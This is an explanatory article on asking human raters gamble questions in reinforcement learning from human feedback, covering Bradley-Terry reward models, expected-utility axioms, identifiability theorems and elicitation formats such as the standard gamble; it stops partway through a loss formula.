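# Human feedback over lotteries of responses and uncertain agent outcomes

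## What is a gamble question, and how does it differ from an ordinary comparison?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a rule for it in advance. Its early applications were mostly control problems, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes instruction tuning (teaching a model to answer questions rather than merely continue a text) and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

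Raters in RLHF usually make ordinary comparisons, in which they read a prompt and two definite responses and pick the better one. In a gamble question, at least one option is uncertain. For example, a rater might choose between getting one response for certain and taking a gamble that could give a better response or a worse one. Frank Ramsey proposed measuring preferences this way in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked the idea out in full in 1944.

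### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The basic pipeline has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Finally, the original model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as trained on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers.

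To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. This probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when A's reward is one unit higher, and about 0.88 when it is two units higher. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it. The underlying idea is that each response has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with noise. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well.

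Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights so that the formula gives the highest possible probability to the raters' choices. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(chosen over rejected). This is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two units higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores two units lower. Training therefore adjusts the weights most strongly for pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

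### Ordinal and cardinal information

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Response A is excellent. It explains that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, suggests an alternative to discuss with a pharmacist, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. Response B is safe but gives little information, saying only to ask a pharmacist before combining medicines. Response C is dangerously wrong because it says the combination is fine and gives a dose.

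Any competent rater will put A first, B second and C last. But two raters who agree on this order can still disagree about where B falls between A and C. One might think B is nearly as good as A, because preventing bleeding matters most. The other might think B is only a little better than C, because people who get a brush-off often take the pill anyway. If both raters answer without error, they will give identical answers to all three ordinary comparisons.

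Ordinary comparisons and gamble questions both give ordinal information, which is the order of the outcomes. Gamble questions also give cardinal information, which includes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that any set of numbers in the right order represents an ordinal preference as well as any other, so averages of such numbers mean nothing. Suppose A, B and C are assigned the numbers 3, 2 and 0. An even chance of A or C averages 1.5, which is less than B's 2. If A's number is 10 instead, the order is the same, but the gamble averages 5, which is more than B's 2.

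Bradley-Terry rewards already have gaps between responses, not just ranks, but the gaps come from how often raters agree. Suppose 90% of raters choose A over B and 99% choose B over C. The formula puts A ahead of B by the logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and B ahead of C by the logarithm of 99, about 4.6. On a scale with C at 0 and A at 1, B lands at about 0.68. If everyone can easily see that one answer is slightly better than another, the fitted gap will be large although nobody cares much about the difference. Whether such gaps can measure strength of preference depends on what one assumes about the noise in people's choices.

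### The gamble question

A gamble question directly tests how much better one response is than another. For example, would you rather the patient received response B for certain, or response A with probability p and response C otherwise?

At p = 0.5, the rater who thinks B is nearly as good as A will choose B, and the rater who thinks B is barely better than C will choose the gamble. No number of error-free ordinary comparisons could distinguish these two raters as this question does, because both prefer A to B and B to C.

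The arithmetic is short if people judge a gamble by its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Set the utility of C at 0 and the utility of A at 1. The gamble is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p. A rater who takes B at p = 0.9 must give B a utility of at least 0.9, and so must think the step from C up to B at least nine times as large as the step from B up to A. One answer gives only a bound of this kind. If the questioner keeps changing p until the rater cannot choose between the two options, the bound closes to a number:

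p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

This procedure is called the standard gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who ranks holidays in Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. If that person finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

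All of this assumes that people's choices between gambles follow expected utility, which is a weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this by replacing the assumption with conditions on preferences that one can inspect separately.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability, where the probabilities add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. The outcomes can also be chatbot responses. A sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome at probability 1, and the prize in a lottery can be another lottery. The theory assumes that people care only about the overall chances, so it treats a coin toss between B and a 90% chance of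 A (with C otherwise) as a 50% chance of B, a 45% chance of A and a 5% chance of C.

The first axiom, completeness, requires that a person can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or finding them equally good. For example, a rater offered either B for certain or a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C can say which is better, or that they are equally good. Completeness is easier to accept when A, B and C are answers to the same question than when they are outcomes of very different kinds. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires a view on every pair, and ask only that a person's existing views could be extended to the remaining pairs without contradiction.

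Transitivity requires that a rater who likes lottery A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. The same holds for strict preference. The usual defence is that someone with circular preferences would accept a series of trades, each consistent with her preferences, that left her with what she started with and less money.

Continuity requires that for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For the warfarin question, there must be some p, perhaps 0.97, at which the rater is indifferent between B and the gamble. The standard gamble measures this p, so it needs the axiom to hold. A rater violates continuity if she refuses the gamble at every probability short of certainty because C could kill someone and no improvement in helpfulness is worth that risk. The Stanford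 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that people who say they would never risk death for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance of being run over.

Of the axioms, independence contributes most to the weighted average. It requires that if a person prefers one lottery to another, she keeps that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For example, a rater might prefer B to an even chance of A or C. If she had to choose between them before a coin toss that would give her the chosen option on heads and A on tails, she should still choose B, because she gets A on tails either way. Many people violate the axiom in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, though it looks compelling in the abstract.

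### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p1 × u(x1) + p2 × u(x2) + … + pn × u(xn)

where x1 to xn are the outcomes of the lottery L and p1 to pn their probabilities. The function u is her von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

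The running example shows the main idea of the proof. We assign C a utility of 0 and A a utility of 1. By continuity, B is as good as some gamble between A and C. If that gamble has a 0.9 chance of A, B's utility is 0.9. Now suppose a lottery has a 20% chance of A, a 70% chance of B and a 10% chance of C. Independence lets us replace B with the equally good gamble, which leaves only A and C, with a 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83 chance of A. We can reduce every lottery over the three responses to a gamble between A and C in this way. The chance of A in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and a larger chance is better because A is the best outcome.

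The utility function is unique up to a positive affine change, meaning the only changes allowed are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. We can choose the zero point and the unit freely, but the ratios of the gaps between utilities are fixed. In the holiday example, someone who moves Amsterdam from 0 to 1 and Cardiff from 1 to 5 must move Bangkok from 0.75 to 4.

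Adding a constant to every vNM utility or every Bradley-Terry reward has no effect on the choices they predict. Doubling all of a person's vNM utilities also changes none of her choices, because their unit is arbitrary. But the unit of a Bradley-Terry reward depends on how consistently people choose, so doubling all the rewards changes the predictions. If one response was one unit ahead of another, the predicted probability that people choose it rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

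Philosophers disagree about whether u measures something real, such as strength of desire, or only summarizes someone's choices. The second reading may be enough for training a model, because the model needs only values of u whose averages rank lotteries as the person would. The theorem guarantees this on either reading if the person satisfies the axioms.

### Where the lotteries come from

A language model already answers by lottery, because it samples its responses. It assigns probabilities to possible next words, draws one, and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Developers train a distribution over responses, and a user who asks once gets a single draw from it.

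Suppose the model's knowledge of drug interactions is patchy. When it attempts a detailed answer, it produces A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. When it is cautious, it always produces B. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, and with A at 1 and C at 0, the detailed style averages 0.8. If the reward model puts B at 0.68, training will push the model towards detailed answers, and one patient in five will get the dangerous response, C. If it puts B at 0.95, training will push the model towards caution. Both reward models rank the three responses correctly, but the value of B determines whether training favours the gamble or the certain response, even if no rater has been asked to choose between them. The ranking would be enough if the model could produce A every time.

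For agents, meaning systems that take actions rather than only write answers, outcomes also depend on chance in the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual formal description, in which the environment is a probability distribution over the next state, given the current state and the action. Suppose a user asks a software agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of old backups. Usually the folder held nothing of value, but occasionally it held the only copy of someone's work. The action is a lottery over those outcomes, and a rater who compares recordings of two agents sees one draw from each agent's lottery.

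The warfarin gamble included the probability p, but nobody tells the rater how likely it is that a backup folder contains something irreplaceable. Decision theorists distinguish choice under risk, where the probabilities are given, from choice under uncertainty, where people must rely on their own beliefs. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the theory to choice under uncertainty. He gave axioms under which a person's choices determine both a utility function and a probability function, which in principle separates what she wants from what she expects. A single preference between two actions does not separate them, because a rater who objects to deleting the folder may think the loss would be terrible or may think it is likely.

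Finally, vNM utilities do not show whether one person values an outcome more than another person does. Two people can have the same preferences over every holiday lottery even if one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the best of a bad lot". Gambles still matter for adding up many people's rewards, because the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy expected utility. The theorem derives a weighted sum of individual utilities as the measure of what is better for a group.

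## What would answers about gambles tell a reward model that rankings cannot?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible response or action a probability. Suppose that for the warfarin question, policy 1 always gives B, the safe but thin answer, while policy 2 gives A, the excellent answer, 90% of the time and C, the dangerous one, 10% of the time. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the expected utility is u(B) for policy 1 and 0.9 for policy 2. Policy 2 is better by 0.3 if u(B) is 0.6, but policy 1 is better by 0.05 if u(B) is 0.95. The ranking A, B, C is the same in both cases, so a developer who has only the ranking can't tell which policy to prefer.

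Showing raters samples from the two policies doesn't reveal which policy they prefer. Nine times in ten, a rater sees A from policy 2 next to B from policy 1 and picks A. The tenth time, she sees C next to B and picks B. Policy 2 wins 90% of the comparisons whatever u(B) is. If she chooses between B for certain and a 90% chance of A with a 10% chance of C, her answer directly shows which policy she prefers.

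Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring how much a developer could lose by guessing. They consider every reward function that fits the feedback and find the one under which a given choice does worst. Here the ranking allows u(B) to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a developer could lose almost 0.9 by picking policy 1 and almost 0.1, a tenth of the distance between the dangerous answer and the excellent one, by picking policy 2. Policy 2 is the cautious choice by this standard. Once the rater has chosen B over the gamble, u(B) must be at least 0.9, and policy 1 can't be the worse choice. They also list comparisons between policies as a new type of feedback. Such a comparison is a gamble question, because each policy is a lottery over what will happen.

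### What each kind of feedback leaves undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what developers could learn from unlimited amounts of several kinds of feedback. For each kind, they looked for changes to a reward function that would leave all the feedback the same. No amount of data can reveal such a change, but it may be harmless if both reward functions lead to the same best policy.

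Their setting is an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Each transition (a state, an action and the next state) has a reward. A trajectory is a whole run, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. The return of either is the sum of its rewards, with each successive reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. The theorems below assume that raters judge behaviour by its return, although some models of preference use regret instead.

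Theorem 3.8 is about noisy comparisons of fragments. The noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with a known parameter β for how consistently people choose. Such comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can happen. To see why, let a rater compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If she prefers the step with probability P, its reward is

R = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P))

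With β = 1 and P = 0.9, the reward is about 2.2. Few rating tasks include a question like this, because raters would have to judge whether one isolated step is better than nothing.

Theorem 3.9 covers the more usual case in which raters compare complete trajectories, from a starting state onwards. The comparisons can't determine rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach. They also can't detect a change called potential shaping, which works like a deposit. The agent receives an amount Φ(s) on entering a state s and pays it back on leaving:

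R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the deposits cancel except for the one at the start, so the return falls by Φ of the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, every return falls by k and every comparison stays the same. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, so it is harmless for training.

Next, suppose raters make no mistakes. Theorem 3.10 bounds what their comparisons of fragments leave open. The comparisons never determine the unit, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the order of the returns unchanged. At worst, they leave open any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and keeps zero at zero. How much they leave open depends on the environment. In one example from the proof, an agent can repeat an action worth 1 or take an action worth 1 + γ. Taking the first action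 twice has the same return as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards without noise or gambles. But a chatbot that answers once and then stops has no steps to add up, so error-free comparisons of its responses show only their order.

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.11 that error-free comparisons of complete trajectories can never determine the unit of reward, detect potential shaping, or determine the rewards of unreachable transitions. In some environments, these comparisons also cannot detect other changes to the reward, which the paper does not fully characterize.

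Theorem 3.12 shows that preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories leave open the same three things as in Theorem 3.11 and, in every environment, nothing else. The result follows from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, with the return as the utility function. Lottery preferences determine the returns except for their zero point and unit, and Skalse and colleagues show which changes to the individual rewards in a given environment alter nothing else about the returns. None of those changes affects which policy is best in that environment.

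Lottery answers about outcomes also stay useful when the odds change. Suppose a rater has u(B) = 0.95, and further training cuts policy 2's rate of dangerous answers from 10% to 3%. Policy 2 is now worth 0.97, so she should switch to it. A developer could work this out from u(B), but not from knowing only that she preferred policy 1 to the old policy 2. Skalse and colleagues prove a related result for feedback that fixes only the average reward of each action, not the rewards of its possible outcomes. Such feedback puts essentially no constraint on the action's new average reward when the probabilities of those outcomes change.

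### Why noisy comparisons seem to contain cardinal information

These theorems assume a known mathematical form for the mistakes people make in comparisons, which is why noisy comparisons determine more than error-free ones. Under Theorem 3.9, they even determine the unit that lotteries leave open, so gamble questions look unnecessary if the assumption holds.

The usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption explicit. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a person who adds a random error to the utility of each option and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice. We can then use the formula to work backwards from the percentage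 of the time an option is chosen to the gap in utility.

The estimated gaps between answers depend on the assumed error distribution. In the earlier example, 90% of raters choose A over B and 99% choose B over C, so logistic errors put B at 0.68 on the scale from C to A. If the difference in errors followed a normal distribution, the gaps would be 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations, and B would be at 0.64. A developer could in principle find out which distribution is right by comparing A with C. C, the dangerous answer, should win about once in 900 comparisons under logistic errors and about once in 6,500 under normal ones, so the test would take thousands of repetitions of a single question.

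Raters' errors might also be unrelated to how much better one response is than the other. If raters always knew which response was better but clicked the wrong button 5% of the time, every comparison would split 95 to 5, and the percentages would show only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise contain no such cardinal information. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any simple model of how behaviour relates to preferences will be wrong to some degree, so it matters whether a small error in the model produces a small or a large error in the inferred rewards.

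Even if the logistic assumption were correct, developers would need to know the percentages. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that many Bradley-Terry choices by a person with fixed utilities would reveal those utilities up to an added constant. Choices without noise would not, because a strong preference looks the same as an arbitrary way of breaking a tie. In practice, a dataset often has only one judgment for each pair of responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that if a developer fitted the formula to such data without any restraint, the fitted gap could increase without limit, because the penalty −log P keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Real reward models avoid this through some mixture of regularisation (a deliberate limit on extreme values), the length of training and the need to fit many similar pairs with the same weights, none of which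 measures how much the rater cares.

Ordinary comparisons can also provide cardinal information if the developer makes assumptions about the reward function. Suppose a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's accuracy and brevity, and the developer has scores for both. If the rater is indifferent between one extra point of accuracy and three extra points of brevity, accuracy must have three times the weight. More generally, Aouad and colleagues note that when utility is linear in known features and the set of responses is dense enough, the order of the responses determines all the weights up to a common factor.

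The ranking can't confirm that utility is linear in the weighted sum. Suppose the sums for C, B and A are 0, 6 and 10. If utility equals the sum, B is at 0.6 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. If utility equals the square of the sum, the order is the same but B is at 0.36. A rater with the first utility would choose B over an even chance of A or C, while a rater with the second would choose the gamble.

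Gamble answers also depend on an assumption, because Theorem 3.12 requires people to follow expected utility, without error, for every lottery they consider. A developer who switches from ordinary comparisons to gambles therefore replaces the assumption that mistakes are logistic with one about how people respond to risk. The new assumption at least follows from the four axioms, though raters may not obey them.

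### An impossibility theorem for ordinal data

A language model has to answer many prompts, and improving its responses to one may worsen its responses to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, therefore consider preferences over whole models. They assume that a developer's preferences over models satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the developer must choose among feasible models, which are those that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the starting model. The training data are ordinary comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

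Their Theorem 4.1 states that no algorithm using only such data can find the most preferred feasible model for all possible combinations of developer preferences and sets of feasible models, however many comparisons it receives.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 is better on the second. Suppose two developers agree about the responses to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. They would label every comparison identically and produce identical datasets. An algorithm given the same data and the same two models must choose the same model both times, so its choice will be wrong for one of the developers.

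The argument is valid but narrower than the phrase "ordinal data" suggests. It shows that ordinary training isn't guaranteed to pick the right model, but it doesn't estimate how often training picks the wrong one. A developer who already knows that medical errors matter more than typos could do well without cardinal feedback by weighting the prompts accordingly. The theorem shows only that the comparisons can't supply this knowledge.

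Second, the format of the comparisons matters as much as the fact that they are ordinal. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. If the developers could compare whole models, they would disagree about model 1 and model 2, and their datasets would differ, even though "I prefer model 1" is as ordinal an answer as "I prefer response A". Answers about gambles are also ordinal, because a rater picks one of two options. The cardinal information comes from the probabilities in those options.

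Third, the proof assumes labels without noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, noise supplies the information that the theorem shows is missing. Suppose one developer cares 100 times as much about the first prompt as the other does. Her utility gaps on that prompt are 100 times as large, so under Bradley-Terry she would choose more consistently there. With enough repeated comparisons, the two developers' percentages would differ, and the proof would fail. In effect, the model uses the size of people's random errors as a common unit for all prompts, so Theorem 4.1 is compatible with the far more optimistic Theorem 3.8.

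Whitfill and Slocum argue that the consistency of people's choices is a bad measure of importance. In one of their examples, one improvement removes an obvious spelling error and another replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would treat the improvements as equally important.

This could lead to the wrong model being preferred. In another of their illustrations, model A fixes a critical medical error worth 100 units of utility, while model B makes two minor improvements worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A adds more utility in total, 100 units to 0.4. If these utilities were Bradley-Terry rewards, people would choose a 0.2-unit improvement only 55% of the time. But suppose the minor improvements are obvious spelling fixes, and all three improvements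 win 99% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then 4.6 for each, and model B comes out ahead by 9.2 to 4.6.

The medical fix could even end up with a smaller reward gap than a spelling fix, rather than an equal one, because anyone can spot a misspelt word but many raters can't tell whether a drug dose is right. If only 70% of raters recognised the better medical answer, its fitted gap would be about 0.85, less than a fifth of the gap for a spelling fix.

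### Gambles within one prompt don't solve the problem

Asking standard gambles on every prompt would not remove the difficulty if each gamble involved only responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum define preferences on a prompt over probability distributions of responses, so the two developers in the proof of Theorem 4.1 agree on every within-prompt gamble as well as on the ranking of responses to each prompt. The proof would therefore still hold if the dataset included answers to all those gambles.

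The algebra shows what is missing. Given the four axioms, Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's preferences over models have the form

V(π) = sum over prompts x and responses y of π(y | x) × r(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Within-prompt gambles give a utility function u_x for each prompt, but its zero point and unit are arbitrary. The reward that the formula needs is therefore

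r(x, y) = a_x × u_x(y) + b_x

with an unknown positive number a_x and an unknown constant b_x for each prompt. The constants don't matter. The model's probabilities for each prompt add up to one, so b_x contributes the same amount to every model's value. But the multipliers do matter, because a_x determines how much a given improvement on prompt x counts against improvements elsewhere. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the full preference over models leaves only one multiplier free, common to all prompts. With 1,000 prompts, within-prompt gambles leave 1,000 multipliers free, and so 999 ratios unknown.

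In the warfarin question, A is at 1 and C is at 0. A second request could be to proofread a cover letter, with the corrected letter at 1 and a letter that still has a typo at 0. Both scales run from 0 to 1 only because the developer chose that range. If one model gives A but leaves the typo, and another gives C but corrects it, the models are equally good on these scales. Gambles between A, B and C, or between different versions of the letter, could not show that one model is better.

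A gamble that mixes the prompts could. Suppose a computer picks the warfarin question with probability q and the cover letter with probability 1 − q. The rater chooses between a model that would give A or the letter with the typo and a model that would give C or the corrected letter. Write a_w and a_l for the multipliers of the warfarin question and the letter. The expected utility of the first model is then higher by q × a_w, and that of the second by (1 − q) × a_l. If she is indifferent at some q, then

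a_w / a_l = (1 − q) / q

Indifference at q = 0.01, for example, would mean the medical improvement is 99 times as important as the spelling correction. This ratio is for one occurrence of each request. To compare two models in use, a developer would also multiply the importance of each improvement by how often people make that request.

Linking n prompts in this way takes at least n − 1 measurements, perhaps by comparing each prompt to the same reference prompt. A reward model might generalise from a sample of links, just as it does from a sample of comparisons. Instead of using probabilities, raters could say how many typos they would accept to avoid one dangerous answer, if the values of typos add up. Whitfill and Slocum used money as the common unit, asking annotators what they would pay for each improvement.

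The need for mixed gambles is easy to miss in Theorem 3.12. In a chatbot setting, the prompts are the starting states, and the theorem allows lotteries over trajectories from any of them. So it already assumes that a rater can compare a chance of a better medical answer with a chance of a better cover letter. A dataset with gambles about only one prompt at a time doesn't meet this condition. (The scales of different people raise a similar problem, which mixing prompts does nothing to solve.)

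### When cardinal information changes the result

Cardinal information adds nothing if a model can, with certainty, give the best response to every prompt without making its other responses worse. If it can correct the cover letter without making the warfarin answer worse, it doesn't matter which is more important. An agent whose actions always have the same known results also needs only a ranking, because a ranking identifies the best trajectory from each starting point.

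Trained language models don't meet this condition, partly because developers usually penalise them for moving away from the starting model. Developers usually measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the weight on this penalty controls how aggressively training pushes a model towards high-reward responses. If the weight is λ, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

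This makes the final policy a lottery whose odds depend on the gaps between rewards. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, λ is 1, and the rewards of A and C are 4 and 0. If B's reward is 2.4, which is 0.6 of the way up the scale, the trained model gives A 78% of the time, B 21% and C 1%. If B's reward is 3.8, or 0.95 of the way up, the ranking is the same, but the trained model gives A 47% of the time, B 52% and C 1%.

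The penalty also makes each prompt's multiplier matter. If a starting model is equally likely to give a good or a bad response, a reward gap of 1 raises the chance of the good one to 73%, while a gap of 4 raises it to 98%. Training with a single penalty therefore moves the model further on prompts with larger gaps. Gölz and colleagues avoid this issue by analysing one prompt at a time and assuming the model can use the best distribution of responses for each. This simplification is reasonable for their question, but it removes the trade-offs that Whitfill and Slocum study.

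A second reason is limited capacity. The same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for this during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it started. Trade-offs between prompts could explain this, but so could mislabelled comparisons or ordinary failures to generalise.

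They also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model stood in for human judgment. One language model learned only which response in each pair had the higher reward, and another learned the size of the difference. The second achieved a 50% higher average reward, measured relative to the starting model. It did about as well as the first on pairs with small differences and better on pairs with large ones. Since the labels contained no human error, this suggests how much accurate cardinal data could help when a model can't improve everywhere at once, but it doesn't show that people can provide such data.

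Cardinal information matters when outcomes are random. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the feedback they study is sufficient for finding a best policy in a fixed environment. They single out error-free comparisons as an exception, because the order alone isn't enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose that, for the agent that might delete a folder of old backups, a harmless deletion has a utility of 1, losing someone's only copy has a utility of 0, and leaving the folder alone has a utility of u. The agent should delete the folder only if the chance of a loss is below 1 − u, which is 2% if u is 0.98 and 30% if u is 0.7. Both values of u are consistent with the same ranking of the three outcomes, so the ranking can't be used to choose between these thresholds.

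## How would gamble questions be asked and used in training?

A developer can use several question formats to find u(B), the utility of the safe but thin warfarin answer on a scale where the dangerous answer C is 0 and the excellent answer A is 1. All of them give the same number if the rater follows expected utility without error. If she doesn't, the result depends on the format.

### Four formats

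In the simplest format, a rater chooses once between B and the gamble at a fixed p. This choice shows only whether u(B) is above or below p.

The probability equivalent is another name for the standard gamble, which searches for the p that makes the rater indifferent. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical version. The patient imagines living with a health condition and decides whether to take a pill that would cure it p percent of the time and otherwise cause a painless death. The questioner varies p until the patient's answer changes.

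The certainty equivalent method keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure option. This is easy with money, because the questioner can ask what sum is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Chatbot responses don't vary continuously, so the developer would need a series of warfarin answers ranging in quality from C up to A. The rater would pick the answer that is as good as an even chance of A or C, and that answer would have a utility of 0.5. To find the answer with a utility of 0.75, she would next consider an even chance of A or the answer she just picked. If her first pick was wrong, her next one will probably be wrong too.

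McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, proposed comparing lotteries with other lotteries. The rater might choose between a 50% chance of B and a chance q of A, with C as the other outcome in both. She is indifferent when 0.5 × u(B) = q, so u(B) = 2q, and a rater with u(B) = 0.9 switches at q = 0.45. The method removes the sure option, which people tend to find especially attractive, and no question relies on the answer to an earlier one. An experiment in Andreoni and Sprenger's *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2010) supports removing the sure option, since expected utility performed well away from certainty but failed near it for about 40% of subjects. The drawback is lower precision, because an error of 0.03 in q becomes an error of 0.06 in u(B).

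### Why probability and certainty equivalents disagree

Suppose someone says that $40 for certain is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Later, the experimenter offers her $40 for certain and asks what chance of $100 would be equally good. She should say 50%, since this is the same comparison with a different number missing. This holds even if she treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%, because she would do so both times.

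Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this test in four experiments, using gains and losses and asking the two questions in either order. They found serious inconsistencies in all four. Random error could bias the answers, but not in the pattern they observed. None of the five psychological explanations they considered, including anchoring and regret, could account for the pattern on its own.

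Their preferred explanation is a shift in the reference point. When the question fixes the sure $40, people start to think of it as theirs. They then see the gamble as a chance to gain $60 or lose $40, and become more cautious. A rater who thinks of B as the answer the patient already has would likewise see C as a loss and ask for a higher chance of A before giving B up. The estimate of u(B) from her probability equivalent would then be too high.

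### Bisection

A developer can find a probability equivalent with a series of yes/no choices, each of which halves the remaining range. For a rater with u(B) = 0.9, the series runs as follows:

| Question | Chance of A in the gamble | Rater's choice | Remaining range for u(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | B | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | B | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | B | 0.875 to 1 |
| 4 | 93.75% | the gamble | 0.875 to 0.9375 |
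| 5 | 90.625% | the gamble | 0.875 to 0.90625 |

After n consistent answers, u(B) is located within an interval of width 1/2ⁿ, or 1/32 for five answers. But bisection never revisits an answer, so if the rater misclicks on question 1 and answers the other four correctly, the series ends between 0.469 and 0.5. Errors also become more likely as the series goes on, because p approaches the rater's indifference point, where Chajewska and colleagues note that people answer least reliably. They also cite research showing that the final value depends on the order of the questions, for example on whether p alternates between high and low values or falls in small steps.

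A choice list shows all the values of p at once. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, gave 302 UK adults eleven-row lists where the chance of death fell from 100% to 0% in steps of 10 percentage points. Their software prevented anyone from switching back and forth within a list, which made every list consistent but hid the contradictions that would reveal a confused respondent.

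Some of these questions concerned a seizure lasting a single day, which people could not sensibly weigh against immediate death. Robinson and colleagues therefore asked people to value the seizure against an intermediate health state and, separately, that state against death. A developer could treat small flaws the same way. Suppose response D is slightly less complete than A, and a rater finds D as good as an even chance of A or B. If u(A) is 1 and u(B) is 0.9, then u(D) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. This brings back the chaining that McCord and de Neufville wanted to avoid, but here only half of any error in u(B) carries over to u(D).

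### From answers to a reward model

Developers don't need to find indifference points before training. They can fit a reward model directly to yes/no answers. Under expected utility, the reward of a lottery L is the probability-weighted sum of its responses' rewards:

r(L) = p1 × r(y1) + p2 × r(y2) + … + pn × r(yn)

This number takes the place of a single response's reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the rater chooses lottery L over lottery M, the loss is

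loss = −log σ(r(L) − r(M)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

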